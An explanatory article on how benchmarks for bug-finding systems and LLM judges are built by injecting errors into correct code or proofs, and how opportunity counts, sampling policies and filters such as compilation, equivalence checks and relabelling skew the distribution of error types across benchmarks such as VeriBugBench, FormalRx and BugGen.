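# Benchmarks made by injecting errors, and the bias from unevenly distributed error types

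## How benchmarks are built by corrupting correct examples

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to score and compare systems. Error injection is a way to build one for systems that find mistakes, such as software test suites, debugging tools, or large language models (LLMs) that judge another model's work. The builder takes correct examples (working programs, verified proofs, good translations) and has a computer insert mistakes into copies of them, usually one per copy. A system's score is roughly the share of these mistakes that it catches.

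Real mistakes would make better evidence, but they are hard to collect because programmers and mathematicians publish finished work and throw away failed attempts. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, wanted broken proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. Correct Lean proofs were plentiful but large collections of human errors were not, so they made 260,125 broken proofs from 39,492 correct ones and called the dataset APRIL. Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026), in *Tricky²*, judged it infeasible to collect natural LLM coding errors at scale, because few records show which code a model wrote and many codebases are closed. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *VeriBugBench* that collections of real hardware bugs exist but are costly to enlarge.

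Labelling naturally occurring errors also takes a lot of work. No program can certify that a proof written in ordinary language is wrong, and *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) acknowledges that human graders are hard to replace. Injected errors don't need a grader, because the builder already knows each error's type and location and has the correct version to use as a model repair.

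### One program, three rules

Take a short Python function that returns the largest number in a list of whole numbers:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

This is the *seed example*, the correct code that the builder will corrupt. A *mutation rule* is a fixed recipe for inserting one kind of error, and an *opportunity* is a place in the seed example where the rule can act. Suppose the builder has three rules. The comparison rule turns `>` into `>=`. The index rule adds one to a list index. The deletion rule removes a single-line statement. The seed example has one opportunity for each of the first two rules and three for the deletion rule. This makes five *mutants*, each a copy of the seed example with one rule applied once.

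| Rule | Change | Effect | In the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | `x > best` becomes `x >= best` | Same result on every list | No |
| Index | `xs[0]` becomes `xs[1]` | Crash on a one-item list, otherwise correct | Yes |
| Deletion | `best = xs[0]` disappears | Crash on every list | Yes |
| Deletion | `best = x` disappears | Python rejects the file | No |
| Deletion | `return best` disappears | The function returns nothing | Yes |

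The last column shows the result of applying two *filters*, checks that discard unusable mutants. One checks whether Python can read the file. The other runs the seed example and the mutant on the same inputs and discards the mutant if the results never differ. A rule's *survival rate* is the share of its mutants that pass every filter. It is zero for the comparison rule, two thirds for the deletion rule, and one for the index rule. The three remaining mutants, called the *retained set*, form the benchmark.

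In this example, the system under evaluation is a test suite with a single test, which checks that `largest([3, 7, 5])` gives 7. Both remaining deletion mutants fail that test, so the suite detects them. The index mutant starts from 7 instead of 3, still ends at 7, and passes, so the suite scores two out of three. A second test, on the list `[4]`, would also catch the index error.

The `>=` version is an *equivalent mutant*: its text differs from the seed example but its behaviour does not, so it contains no error. If it stayed in the benchmark, every system that correctly reported no error would be marked as having missed one. No filter can remove all such mutants, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) proved a consequence for testing in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Suppose an automatic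 method could produce, for a given program, test inputs that distinguish it from every nearby program with different behaviour. Running the program and any neighbour on those inputs would then show whether they are equivalent. So the method can exist only where equivalence is decidable, and for most interesting classes of program it is not.

Practical filters therefore test only a limited number of inputs, so they make some mistakes. If the filter above never tried a one-item list, it would discard the index mutant too, although that mutant contains a bug. Maganti, Gao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *MLIRBench*, a benchmark that asks LLMs how an edit changes the behaviour of a program in a compiler's internal language. They run each original and its mutant on one fixed set of inputs, so an edit that matters only on other inputs is labelled "equivalent". They also keep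 the equivalent mutants, as a class that the LLM has to recognise.

### From error seeding to benchmarks for AI

People have planted errors in programs on purpose for at least fifty years, at first to estimate how many bugs a program had. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 technical report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and explains it by analogy with wildlife censuses. Someone plants *t* known errors in a program, and a debugger who does not know about them looks for bugs. The planted errors should make up about the same share of the errors found as of all the errors in the program. If the debugger finds *s* errors and *c* of them were planted, the total is therefore about *st/c*. In the report's example, a program has 80 bugs of its own and 20 planted ones. A debugger finds 25, including 6 planted, which gives an estimate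 of about 83 in total, or 63 original bugs instead of 80. If 5 of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been exactly 80.

The arithmetic works only if planted and original errors are equally easy to find. The report expressed doubt that all errors are, since some are found at once and others no search finds. One of its remedies made the mix of planted errors part of the design as early as 1977. Errors would be sorted into classes of difficulty and planted in the same proportions as the program's own errors, if those proportions were known.

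Mutation testing also plants errors in a program, but it does so to grade a test suite rather than to estimate how many errors the program already had. Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace it to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971 and to publications of the late 1970s. The tester applies mutation rules, called "mutation operators", throughout a program to create altered versions, or mutants, and runs the tests on each one. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that at least one test detects, excluding any equivalent mutants the tester can identify.

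Two hypotheses connect these tiny edits to real bugs. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so realistic faults lie a few small changes away from the correct program. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests sensitive enough to catch every simple error will also catch most complex ones. Jia and Harman report some support for the coupling effect from Jeff Offutt's experiments on small programs, in which tests built to catch single-change mutants also caught over 99 percent of mutants with two or three changes. Those experiments used only mutants, so they don't show how well the tests would catch mistakes people make. The tests also ran the programs, and an LLM judge that only reads a program may behave differently.

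Error injection is still commonly used to evaluate test suites. *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (Alimadadi and Gharachorlu, 2026) derives seven new mutation rules from frequent Python bugs and uses them to look for gaps in the tests of 13 open-source applications. More recent benchmarks apply the same procedure to AI systems. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) evaluates six LLM judges on 416 records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital database, each with one planted fault such as a wrong patient or a tenfold dose. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) evaluates reward models, which score another model's output during its training, on 250 pairs of a correct and an incorrect Lean proof. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests both LLMs and BLEU, a formula for measuring text similarity, on its injected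 errors.

The criterion for success depends on the type of system being tested. A test suite succeeds if at least one test fails on the mutant, a judge succeeds if it flags the mutant, and a reward model succeeds if it scores the correct proof above the mutant. The systems that Wang, Chess and colleagues evaluate on APRIL have to repair the mutant so that Lean accepts it.

### Error types and the rules that made them

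Benchmark builders usually break down results by *error type*, the category they assign to each mutant. The simplest choice is to name the type after the rule that produced the mutant, which in the Python example gives one index error and two deletion errors. Sorting the same three mutants by symptom is also accurate but groups them differently, as two crashes (the wrong index and the missing first line) and one wrong return value.

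The same thing happens in real benchmarks, for several reasons. An error may appear far from its cause. When APRIL swaps one theorem in a proof for a similar one, Lean may report an error only many lines later, about something else. One type can also cover opposite edits. Ghafouri's "ignored observation" includes both placing an order that the laboratory result did not justify and omitting an order that it did. One of the five injection strategies in FormalRewardBench introduces no error. Ulusan and colleagues take proofs that are already wrong and add comments that defend the faulty reasoning, so the strategy's name refers to the added comments, and the error itself could be of many kinds. Some builders also re-sort their mutants after injection, as Wang, Huang and colleagues do with a second LLM pass. The number of errors of each type reported for a benchmark therefore depends on who sorted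 them and at what stage.

### Recall, false positives and two averages

*Recall* is the share of mutants that the evaluated system detects. The *false-positive rate* is the share of correct examples that it wrongly flags. Suppose an LLM judge reads 100 mutants of three types, and the 100 seed examples they came from:

| Examples | Number | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing statement | 80 | 72 | Recall 90% |
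| Wrong comparison | 15 | 6 | Recall 40% |
| Wrong index | 5 | 1 | Recall 20% |
| Correct seed examples | 100 | 12 | False-positive rate 12% |

Two obvious averages combine the judge's three recalls into one number, and both use the same answers. The *micro-average* counts every mutant equally, which gives 72 + 6 + 1 detections out of 100 mutants, or 79 percent. The *macro-average* counts every error type equally, however many mutants it has, which gives the mean of 90, 40 and 20, or 50 percent.

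Recall should be reported with the false-positive rate, because a judge that flags everything has perfect recall. Mutation testing could mostly ignore this problem, since the tests have to pass on the original program before any mutants are tested. LLM judges, however, can flag many correct examples. When Ghafouri showed them only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56 percent of the correct records. They flagged mutants no more often than the originals when the fault left the answer unchanged, because the two looked identical. Ghafouri's main measure is therefore the rate at which a judge flags mutants minus the rate at which it flags the matching originals. The study also includes 60 harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that judges are not reacting to any change at all.

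The micro-average and the macro-average agree when every error type has the same number of mutants, and some benchmark builders make the numbers equal. Ulusan and colleagues drew 50 pairs from each of their five strategies. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), a study of LLM judges that check mathematical reasoning, uses 720 correct solutions and makes one corrupted copy of each for each of four error types. This design excludes any solution to which one of the four types can't be applied.

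Many benchmarks are not balanced this way. In APRIL, one of the four mutation rules, the theorem swap, produced 59.5 percent of the broken proofs. Six of Ghafouri's eight error types have 60 mutants each, while wrong doses have 18. The small Python function was also unbalanced, since deletion produced three of the five mutants and two of the three that remained, and none remained from the comparison rule. When a benchmark like this gives a single overall score in which every mutant counts equally, the common error types determine most of that score. A system can do badly on a rare type, or never be tested on a type whose mutants were all filtered out, without any visible effect on the score.

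## How often each mutation rule can be applied and is tried

The number of mutants that each error type contributes to a benchmark is the product of three quantities. For error type *k*, let *O*ₖ be the number of opportunities in the seed examples. Let *t*ₖ be the share tried, the fraction of those opportunities at which the builder actually makes a mutant, and let *s*ₖ be the survival rate of the mutants made. The retained count is

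*n*ₖ = *O*ₖ × *t*ₖ × *s*ₖ

and the type's share of the benchmark mix is *n*ₖ divided by the total over all types. The identity holds by definition as long as the builder counts each opportunity at most once. If an error type covers several rules, its count is the sum of theirs.

In the Python example, the builder tried every opportunity, so the share tried was 1 for every rule and the deletion rule's count was 3 × 1 × 2/3 = 2.

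Because the factors multiply, they can compound or cancel. If one rule has ten times as many opportunities as another, but the builder tries a tenth as large a share of them, the two rules produce equal numbers of candidates, and any difference in the final counts comes from filtering. A low final count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the construct was rare in the seed examples, the sampler seldom selected it, or the filters removed nearly all the candidates.

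### Opportunities depend on the seed examples

A rule that changes comparisons can only be applied to code that contains them, so the choice of seed examples affects how often each rule can be used. Parsai, Demeyer and De Busser (2020), in *C++11/14 Mutation Operators Based on Common Fault Patterns*, wrote four rules for newer features of C++ and looked for every place to apply them in seven open-source projects. One rule changes how a lambda expression (a small unnamed function) gets access to the variables around it. Of its 190 opportunities, 189 were in one project, a media sequencer called i-score. The rule accounts for 24 percent of all the mutants when i-score is included, but only one in 280 when it is left out. Similarly, 18 of the 20 opportunities for a rule about initialising lists were in a program that processes DNA data. Parsai and colleagues point to project size and uneven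 adoption as reasons, since some projects use mostly one of the new features.

Sampling mutation rules in proportion to their opportunities reproduces this unevenness in the benchmark. In *STMutants*, Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026) made ten mutants from each of 11 programs in Structured Text, a language for industrial controllers. They weighted each of seven rule categories by its share of the program's opportunities, and planned at least one mutant per applicable category where the budget allowed. Of the 110 mutants, 41 had changed constants and 36 had changed comparisons, together 70 percent. Only 2 had wrong initial values. Most of the programs were numerical routines full of constants and threshold checks, and few had a suitable initialisation to alter, so Kabir and colleagues treat their results for wrong initial values as illustrative only.

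The planned minimum was a weak safeguard. Kabir and colleagues illustrate their seven categories by applying all of them to one program, a sine-wave generator, but the ten mutants they list for it come from only three categories.

A rule can also apply to few programs when it depends on knowledge of the subject. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) defined five classes of mutation for scientific code and had LLMs write the mutants for 12 small programs. They decided in advance that at least four of the five classes should each yield five or more non-equivalent mutants on at least 9 of the 12 programs. Only the class that changes hyperparameters (settings such as a tolerance or an assumed noise level) did so, on exactly 9 programs.

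| Class of mutation | Programs with at least five non-equivalent mutants | Programs where the class applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter changes | 9 | 9 |
| Trajectory distortions | 5 | 6 |
| Swapped library functions | 5 | 7 |
| Changed constants | 4 | 8 |
| Structural changes to the algorithm | 1 | 6 |

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to their assumption that every class would suit every program. That explains the results well for the trajectory class, which met the threshold on five of the six programs where it applied, but not for the structural class, which met it on only one of six. Because only non-equivalent mutants count toward the threshold, a class can miss it when too many of its mutants are equivalent, as well as when a program has too few places to apply it.

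### VeriBugBench: 167,750 opportunities, 2,608 mutants

VeriBugBench shows how a different sampling policy affects the mix of error types. Meng and colleagues built it from 45 open-source designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of their 19 mutation rules reverses a kind of repair they found in the histories of Verilog projects. For example, if engineers often fix a bug by inserting a missing assignment, the corresponding rule deletes one.

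A mutation rule has three parts: a pattern for the code element to change, a condition on the surrounding code, and the change itself. The pattern and the condition determine where the rule can be applied. For instance, the rule that deletes a certain kind of assignment applies only where that assignment is its own statement.

Meng and colleagues found 167,750 opportunities and made 7,358 distinct candidates from them. They kept the 2,608 candidates that compiled, ran to completion and changed the recorded output. Overall, then, they tried 4.4 percent of the opportunities, and 35.4 percent of the candidates survived. The mix changed a great deal on the way:

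| Family of rules | Rules | Opportunities | Share | Retained | Share | Retained per 1,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vector and access | 6 | 93,957 | 56.0% | 593 | 22.7% | 6 |
| Assignment | 6 | 44,276 | 26.4% | 1,034 | 39.6% | 23 |
| Expression | 3 | 24,693 | 14.7% | 716 | 27.5% | 29 |
| Port | 1 | 2,640 | 1.6% | 52 | 2.0% | 20 |
| Timing | 3 | 2,184 | 1.3% | 213 | 8.2% | 98 |

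Bit-vector and access rules change which bits of a signal, or which element of an array, the code uses. Hardware code is full of such expressions, and these rules accounted for more than half of all opportunities but less than a quarter of the benchmark. Timing rules change the signal edges that trigger a block of code. A timing opportunity was about 15 times as likely as a bit-vector opportunity to become a benchmark mutant. The table's last column is the share tried multiplied by the survival rate, so either factor could explain this difference.

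The sampling policy certainly pushed in this direction. For each project, and for each rule with at least one opportunity there, Meng and colleagues drew 20 opportunities at random. They drew with replacement, so the same opportunity could come up twice, and they then merged the repeats. If a rule has *N* opportunities in a project, the expected number of distinct candidates is

*N* × (1 − (1 − 1/*N*)²⁰)

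This gives 4.9 candidates for 5 opportunities, 12.8 for 20, and 19.8 for 1,000. The share of opportunities tried falls from 99 percent to 64 percent and then to 2 percent. Increasing the opportunities 200-fold, from 5 to 1,000, only quadruples the number of candidates.

With 45 projects, no rule could produce more than 900 candidates. The six bit-vector and access rules could therefore produce at most 5,400, under 6 percent of their opportunities. The limit for the three timing rules was 2,700, more than their total number of opportunities. The policy did not fully equalise the rules, because a rule gets no draws in a project where it has no opportunities. If every rule had produced 20 distinct candidates in every project, there would have been 17,100 candidates instead of 7,358.

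Meng and colleagues report all three factors for the sources of their designs. These were 11 larger projects they collected themselves, 11 designs from the hardware-repair dataset CirFix, and 23 small designs from RTLLM, a benchmark for generating hardware code.

| Source | Opportunities | Share tried | Survival rate | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger projects | 140,510 | 2.5% | 26.1% | 905 |
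| CirFix designs | 24,174 | 7.9% | 42.4% | 810 |
| RTLLM designs | 3,066 | 64.6% | 45.1% | 893 |

The larger projects had 46 times as many opportunities to apply a mutation rule as the RTLLM designs but ended with almost the same number of mutants, mainly because of sampling. The share of opportunities tried was 26 times as high for the RTLLM designs, while the survival rate was only 1.7 times as high.

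This calculation can't be done for the error types, because the paper reports opportunities by family and retained mutants by rule but doesn't report candidate counts by rule or by family. Its tables therefore don't show how much sampling and filtering each affected the error types.

The gap matters most for the rarest rules. The rule that adds a bit range to a signal ended with 8 mutants. The rule that changes a blocking assignment (which takes effect immediately) to a nonblocking one (which takes effect later in the same simulation step) ended with 7. The most productive rule, which deletes part of an expression, had 285. The published counts are too limited to determine how many candidates each rule had. The bit-range rule, for example, could have had 8 candidates that all survived, or 800 of which one in a hundred did. A builder who wanted more of these mutants would need to know which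 is true. It should be possible to find out, because Meng and colleagues released their lists of candidates and recorded the rule that made each one.

### Weighted draws and redraws

A builder can also choose rules by how often people make the corresponding mistakes. Brancas, Carreira and colleagues (2026) did this for Prolog, a logic programming language, in *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?*. They classified 200 bug fixes by students on one university course and based each mutation rule's weight on how often its bug appeared in programs where it could occur. Only 31 of the 141 programs behind the weights used negation, and three of those were missing a negation, so the weight for that bug is 9.7 percent (3 out of 31) rather than 2.1 percent (3 out of 141).

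Their tool, LogMorph, makes a mutant, discards it if it fails to load or passes all the tests, and draws again. This redrawing shifts the mix of mutants away from the planned weights when rules differ in survival rate, the share of their mutants that are kept. If every rule can be applied to a program, a rule's expected share of the output is proportional to its weight times its survival rate. Two rules with equal weights and survival rates of 90 and 30 percent will supply mutants in a ratio of three to one.

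Brancas and colleagues noticed that mutants with a replaced variable or argument almost always passed the checks, so they lowered the weights of those two mutations by hand, by 6 and 4 percentage points. In the resulting 16,000 mutants, most categories came within 2 points of the students' frequencies. Errors involving the cut, an operator that stops Prolog from looking for alternative solutions, still fell from 6.93 percent to 1.30 percent.

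Brancas and colleagues give two explanations for the drop in cut errors: many of the programs contain no cuts, and the tests often fail to react when a cut changes. The first can't fully explain the drop, because only removing a cut requires an existing one, yet both kinds of error shrank by similar factors. Missing cuts fell from 4.95 to 0.95 percent and extra cuts from 1.98 to 0.35 percent. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the drop.

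### Samplers that learn

Some tools adjust how often they try each rule based on how earlier mutants turned out. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) describes an early example, a Google tool that uses mutants to show developers gaps in their tests during code review. The tool looks up earlier mutants from similar code, ranks the rules by whether developers found those mutants useful and how often existing tests missed them, and tries the rules in that order. This suits code review, because a mutant that the tests already catch doesn't reveal a gap. A benchmark built the same way would contain few errors of the types that tests usually catch.

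Other tools favour rules that rarely produce unusable code. *BugGen 2.0* (Luu, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM writes edits that plant bugs in hardware designs. Ordinary code, not the LLM, chooses among 16 mutation types. Every type starts with a penalty score of zero. The score rises by one when an attempt fails, for example because the result does not compile, and falls by one when the system accepts the result, but never below zero. A result that compiles but causes too few test failures does not change the score. Each point multiplies the type's weight by 0.75, up to a cap of 20 points. If two types start with equal chances and one collects five points, its chance drops from 50 percent to 19 percent.

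Such a rule counts the survival rate twice, because types that often fail lose more mutants to the filters and the sampler then tries them less. Suppose two types have equal opportunities and survival rates of 80 and 40 percent. Equal sampling would leave twice as many mutants of the first type as of the second, while sampling in proportion to survival rate would leave four times as many.

BugGen 2.0's penalty works more like a threshold. If a type succeeds more often than it fails, its score keeps returning to near zero and it stays close to full weight, but if it fails more often than it succeeds, its score keeps falling. A type's score may also fall because of other edits in the same attempt. An attempt can contain up to three edits, and when it fails, the system penalizes every type in it because it does not work out which edit was at fault. Resetting the scores to zero for each module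 of the design limits these effects, as does lowering the chance of using the same type twice in one attempt.

Luu and colleagues found between 14 and 16 of the 16 types among the accepted bugs across five designs and three LLMs. When they switched the penalty off for one design, an encryption block, the number of types stayed at 15. The share of candidates that compiled was 78 percent without the penalty and 81 percent with it. But a type counts as present if it appears once, and the comparison does not include each type's share. The penalty could therefore have made the mix more uneven without changing the count. The skew is still a likely consequence of the method's design, but it was not measured.

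Letting an LLM choose the types, as BugGen 1.0 did, can narrow the range much further. On a processor core, BugGen 1.0 covered 7 of the 16 types, while BugGen 2.0 covered 14 with the same LLM and the same quota of 360 accepted results. The two systems also differ in other ways, so their samplers may not explain the whole gap.

BugGen 2.0 uses the same weights to choose mutation types when it enlarges its dataset by making different mutations at the locations of accepted bugs. In two reported runs, these variants made up about 73 percent of the final collection. The system excludes the original type at each location, which should make the distribution of types somewhat more even.

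### Where a learned ranking spends its budget

A tool can also make every mutant first, predict how useful each one will be, and keep only the top few percent. *Where Does the Budget Go?* (Rostami, Sohn and Papadakis, 2026) studies two such rankings. FaRM favours mutants that seem likely to lead testers to real bugs, and Subsuming favours mutants whose detection would imply that others are detected too. The paper applies both to 1,692 short C programs from programming competitions and to 45 real bugs from four large C projects.

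Rostami and colleagues measured concentration by line of code, not by mutation rule. In the large projects, with a budget of 2 percent of the mutants, a random selection typically took 14 percent of its mutants from its five most-used lines, compared with 60 percent for FaRM and 69 percent for Subsuming. They suggest that similar mutants in the same piece of code receive similar scores, so when one ranks high, its neighbours do too.

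Concentrating the mutants had a mixed effect on finding real bugs. Rostami and colleagues simulated a tester who writes tests to catch the selected mutants, and measured how often those tests also exposed the real bug. In the large projects, random selection succeeded 84 percent of the time and Subsuming 49 percent. In the short programs, the two learned rankings succeeded 63 and 60 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for random selection, even though they left out the line containing the real bug in about half of the programs.

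As a remedy, Rostami and colleagues propose taking the best-ranked mutant from each line before taking a second from any. With this change, Subsuming's success rate in the large projects rose from 49 to 85 percent. They also tried spreading the selection across mutation rules instead of lines, which raised the rate to 77 percent.

That last result is the closest the study comes to examining error types. It could mean that Subsuming had been favouring a few rules as well as a few lines. But different rules often act on different lines, so spreading the selection over rules would also spread it over lines, which may explain the improvement. The study does not report what share of each selection came from each rule, so anyone who uses a learned ranking to choose mutants for a benchmark would have to count them by rule themselves.

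## What filtering removes from each error type

Mutants usually go through several filters in a row, so an error type's survival rate *s*ₖ is the share of its mutants that compile, times the share of those that pass the next filter, and so on. Survival rates differ between error types, so filtering changes a benchmark's mix as well as shrinking it. They differ because each filter checks for a property that some kinds of edit almost always preserve and others often destroy.

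In *DATALOGBENCH*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published the counts needed to see this rule by rule. Their benchmark asks LLMs to write programs in Datalog, a language in which a program is a list of clauses that derive new facts from known ones. To check whether the benchmark's test inputs would expose a wrong program, they mutated its 136 reference programs and ran the mutants. The mutants are not benchmark items, but they went through two common filters. A mutant had to compile, and its output had to differ from the original's on at least one test input.

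| Mutation rule | Mutants | Compiled | Exposed by the test inputs | Overall survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a clause or a condition | 1,147 | 818 (71%) | 783 (96% of compiled) | 68% |
| Connect conditions through the wrong variable | 801 | 703 (88%) | 657 (93%) | 82% |
| Remove a negation | 72 | 72 (100%) | 69 (96%) | 96% |
| Replace an aggregate, such as min by max | 26 | 26 (100%) | 25 (96%) | 96% |
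| Change how an aggregate groups its data | 28 | 22 (79%) | 21 (95%) | 75% |
| Change a constant | 556 | 556 (100%) | 501 (90%) | 90% |
| Change a comparison | 124 | 124 (100%) | 77 (62%) | 62% |

Deletions and changed comparisons survive filtering at similar rates, but they are mostly removed at different stages. The compiler rejected 29 percent of the deletions and none of the changed comparisons. The test inputs then exposed nearly all the remaining deletions but missed many of the changed comparisons.

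### Compilation

Builders discard mutants that don't compile because the compiler already catches those errors, so a judge or a test suite adds nothing by catching them too. The filter is hardest on edits that remove something the rest of the program needs. Take this Datalog clause, which defines when one point in a network is reachable from another:

`Reachable(X,Z) :- Edge(X,Y), Reachable(Y,Z).`

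Deleting `Edge(X,Y)` leaves nothing to determine X, and deleting `Reachable(Y,Z)` leaves nothing to determine Z, so the compiler rejects both mutants. In a longer clause, where several conditions mention the same variable, a mutant with a deleted condition can compile. Replacing min with max leaves every variable and type in place, so all 26 of those mutants compiled.

Compile errors can still be of interest, but a benchmark made only of compiling mutants contains none. When Li and colleagues had LLMs write Datalog without tools, most of the failed programs did not compile. Of the 2,665 compile failures, 37 percent came from a helper relation that the model used but never declared.

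Wang and colleagues used the same filter for FormalRx, a dataset about *autoformalization*, the translation of mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean. They started with 17,825 correct translations. For each translation, an LLM decided which of 28 error categories could apply and wrote one wrong version per applicable category. This gave 70,832 wrong versions, about four per translation, of which 56,673 (80 percent) compiled.

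Compile rates are reported by source but not by error category. Of the statements from existing benchmarks and datasets, 81 percent compiled, compared with 79 percent of those from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Most failures came from differences between Lean versions. For example, a statement that uses an outdated name for the absolute value of a complex number fails to compile whatever error it contains. Such failures can still change the mix of error types, because types that occur mostly in complex analysis would lose more mutants than others.

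An earlier set of fixed rules, from *FormalAlign* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), had a lower compile rate. Its six rules make wrong translations by changing a constant, changing an exponent, adding a variable, changing a variable's type, swapping = and ≠, or pairing a problem with the Lean version of a different problem. When Wang and colleagues applied these rules to their 17,825 translations, 36,324 of the 62,703 mutants compiled (57.9 percent). Neither paper gives counts by rule, and *FormalAlign* shows the mix of error types in its test sets only as a chart.

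Judging by the rules for injecting errors, filtering probably removes far more of some error types than others. Changing a variable's type can break every expression that relies on the old type. A Lean statement borrowed from another problem was already valid, so it should nearly always compile.

Adding a variable should also pass the compile filter, but it can fail to create an error. In the example Lu and colleagues print, the rule adds a real number *x* to a theorem about the volume of a cone and never uses it. The theorem holds for all *b*, *h* and *v* exactly when it holds for all *b*, *h*, *v* and *x*, so the mutant states the same theorem as its seed example. The compile filter removes mutants of other types and so increases the share of this type, which, at least in this form, contains no error.

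### Equivalence and the limits of the tests

A filter that runs tests discards equivalent mutants together with real errors that the tests don't reach.

The Datalog study shows how hard it is to separate equivalent mutants from missed errors afterwards. The test inputs failed to expose 70 of the mutants from the first two rows of the table. Automatic checks proved 13 of these equivalent but could not classify the other 57. Li and colleagues counted all 70 as missed, so their detection rates are lower bounds.

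Filtering is especially likely to remove small changes to a boundary. Replacing `<` with `<=` matters only if two compared values are equal, which is less likely in a small input, and the median test input has only ten facts. The 62 percent detection rate in the table is for the whole comparison rule, which also turned ≠ into =, a much bigger change. The rate for boundary changes alone was therefore probably lower.

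Li and colleagues report a detection rate of 94.7 percent for their three original mutation rules (the table combines the two kinds of deletion) and 86.6 percent for five rules they added later. They point out that the first figure is partly circular because they used mutants from the original rules to choose the test inputs. The later rules did not influence that choice. One input per task exposed 81.9 percent of the mutants from the original rules, and additional inputs contributed the other 12.8 percentage points.

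The kind of error also seems to matter. Among the later rules, those that alter negations, aggregates and grouping reached a combined 95.8 percent, slightly above the original three, but on only 120 mutants. The shortfall comes from constants and comparisons, which made up 680 of the 800 later mutants and had a combined rate of 85.0 percent. An input reveals either kind of change only if it contains suitable values, and inputs chosen to reveal a missing condition may not contain them.

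The gap may be harmless for the benchmark's own purpose. Li and colleagues wrote six extra inputs to test boundaries in three tasks. When they reran 186 LLM-written programs that had passed the original tests, all of them passed again. The gap would matter more if someone used the mutants as a benchmark for error detection, because the original test inputs would remove more than a third of the comparison errors before any system was tested on them.

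Some errors show up clearly in tests but are still unsuitable for the system under evaluation. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) has 420 tasks from Python and Java projects in which LLMs write *postconditions*, formal statements of what must be true after a piece of code has run. A set of postconditions counts as complete if the correct code satisfies it and every mutant violates it.

Zhang and Zhai dropped mutants that passed all of a project's tests and mutants that threw exceptions in normal use. Code that crashes never reaches the point where a postcondition applies. In the `largest` example, the mutant without its first line crashes on every list, so the exception filter would remove it but keep the mutant that returns nothing. Postconditions also can't detect an error that changes only how long the code takes, since the final state is the same.

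### Label checks

A mutant can compile and contain a real error but be labeled with the wrong error type. The results by error type would then be wrong even if the overall score were right. Wang and colleagues therefore had an LLM compare each compiled mutant with its original and categorize the error again. They kept the 52,521 mutants (93 percent) that received a stable and unambiguous label.

This check moves some mutants to a different error type and removes others. In one case, the first pass changed "if and only if" to a one-way implication and labelled the result a conclusion error, a catch-all category for mistakes in a theorem's claim. The second pass relabelled it as a misused logical connective, because the classification gives the nature of an error priority over its location.

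With relabelling, a single survival rate per type no longer determines the final counts. If *m*ⱼ compiled mutants start with label *j*, and a share *p*ⱼₖ of them end with label *k*, then the final count for type *k* is

*n*ₖ = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ × *p*ⱼₖ

Suppose a builder has 1,000 conclusion errors and 1,000 connective errors, and the check removes 10 percent of each. If the check also relabels 300 of the remaining conclusion errors as connective errors, the benchmark ends up with 600 conclusion errors and 1,200 connective errors. Connective errors are then twice as common, even though the check removed 100 errors of each type.

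Final counts in FormalRx range from 7,243 missing premises to 58 cases that confuse integration with differentiation. Without counts at each stage, we can't tell whether the low number comes from injection, compilation or relabelling.

Relabelling probably affects similar categories most. Wang and colleagues manually inspected 200 retained mutants and found that 196 were labelled correctly. Most of the mistakes involved similar categories, such as a wrong type of mathematical object and a wrong domain for a variable. In a separate evaluation, experts accepted only 86 percent of 240 relabelling decisions. That sample was spread across categories and difficulty levels, which may explain part of the difference.

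Builders can also check a label by requiring a particular symptom. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Many Verus proofs depend on *loop invariants*, properties that must hold before a loop starts and after each pass through it. For each of 142 proofs, they asked an LLM to damage one invariant in three ways, by strengthening, weakening and removing it.

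Yang and colleagues kept 187 of the 426 attempts, or 44 percent. A mutant had to compile but fail verification, differ from the original in exactly one invariant, and produce the expected error message. The expected message was that an invariant was false before the loop if the mutant had a strengthened invariant, and that an invariant failed at the end of a pass if it had a weakened or removed one. In describing the filtering, they give only the total, not the number from each prompt.

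One of their examples suggests that the required message could favour strengthening. A function adds the numbers from 1 to *n* using a counter *i*. Its two invariants are that the sum so far equals *i*(*i* + 1)/2 and that *i* ≤ *n*. Strengthening the second to *i* < *n* produces the expected message, because *i* < *n* is false at the start when *n* is zero.

Removing *i* ≤ *n* also breaks the proof, but at the function's final claim and with a different message. The remaining invariant still holds after every pass, but Verus can no longer show that *i* equals *n* when the loop ends. The filter would discard this mutant and, for the same reason, the one without the other invariant. A removal survives the filter only if another invariant depended on the missing one. If many of the 142 proofs are like this example, strengthened invariants make up most of the 187.

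### Manual review

People can catch invalid mutants that automatic filters miss, but they are slow. The Lean experts who evaluated FormalAlign each needed about three hours for 80 translations. At that pace, one expert would need more than 2,100 hours to read FormalRx's 56,673 compiled mutants once. Builders therefore tend to review a sample or only the difficult cases.

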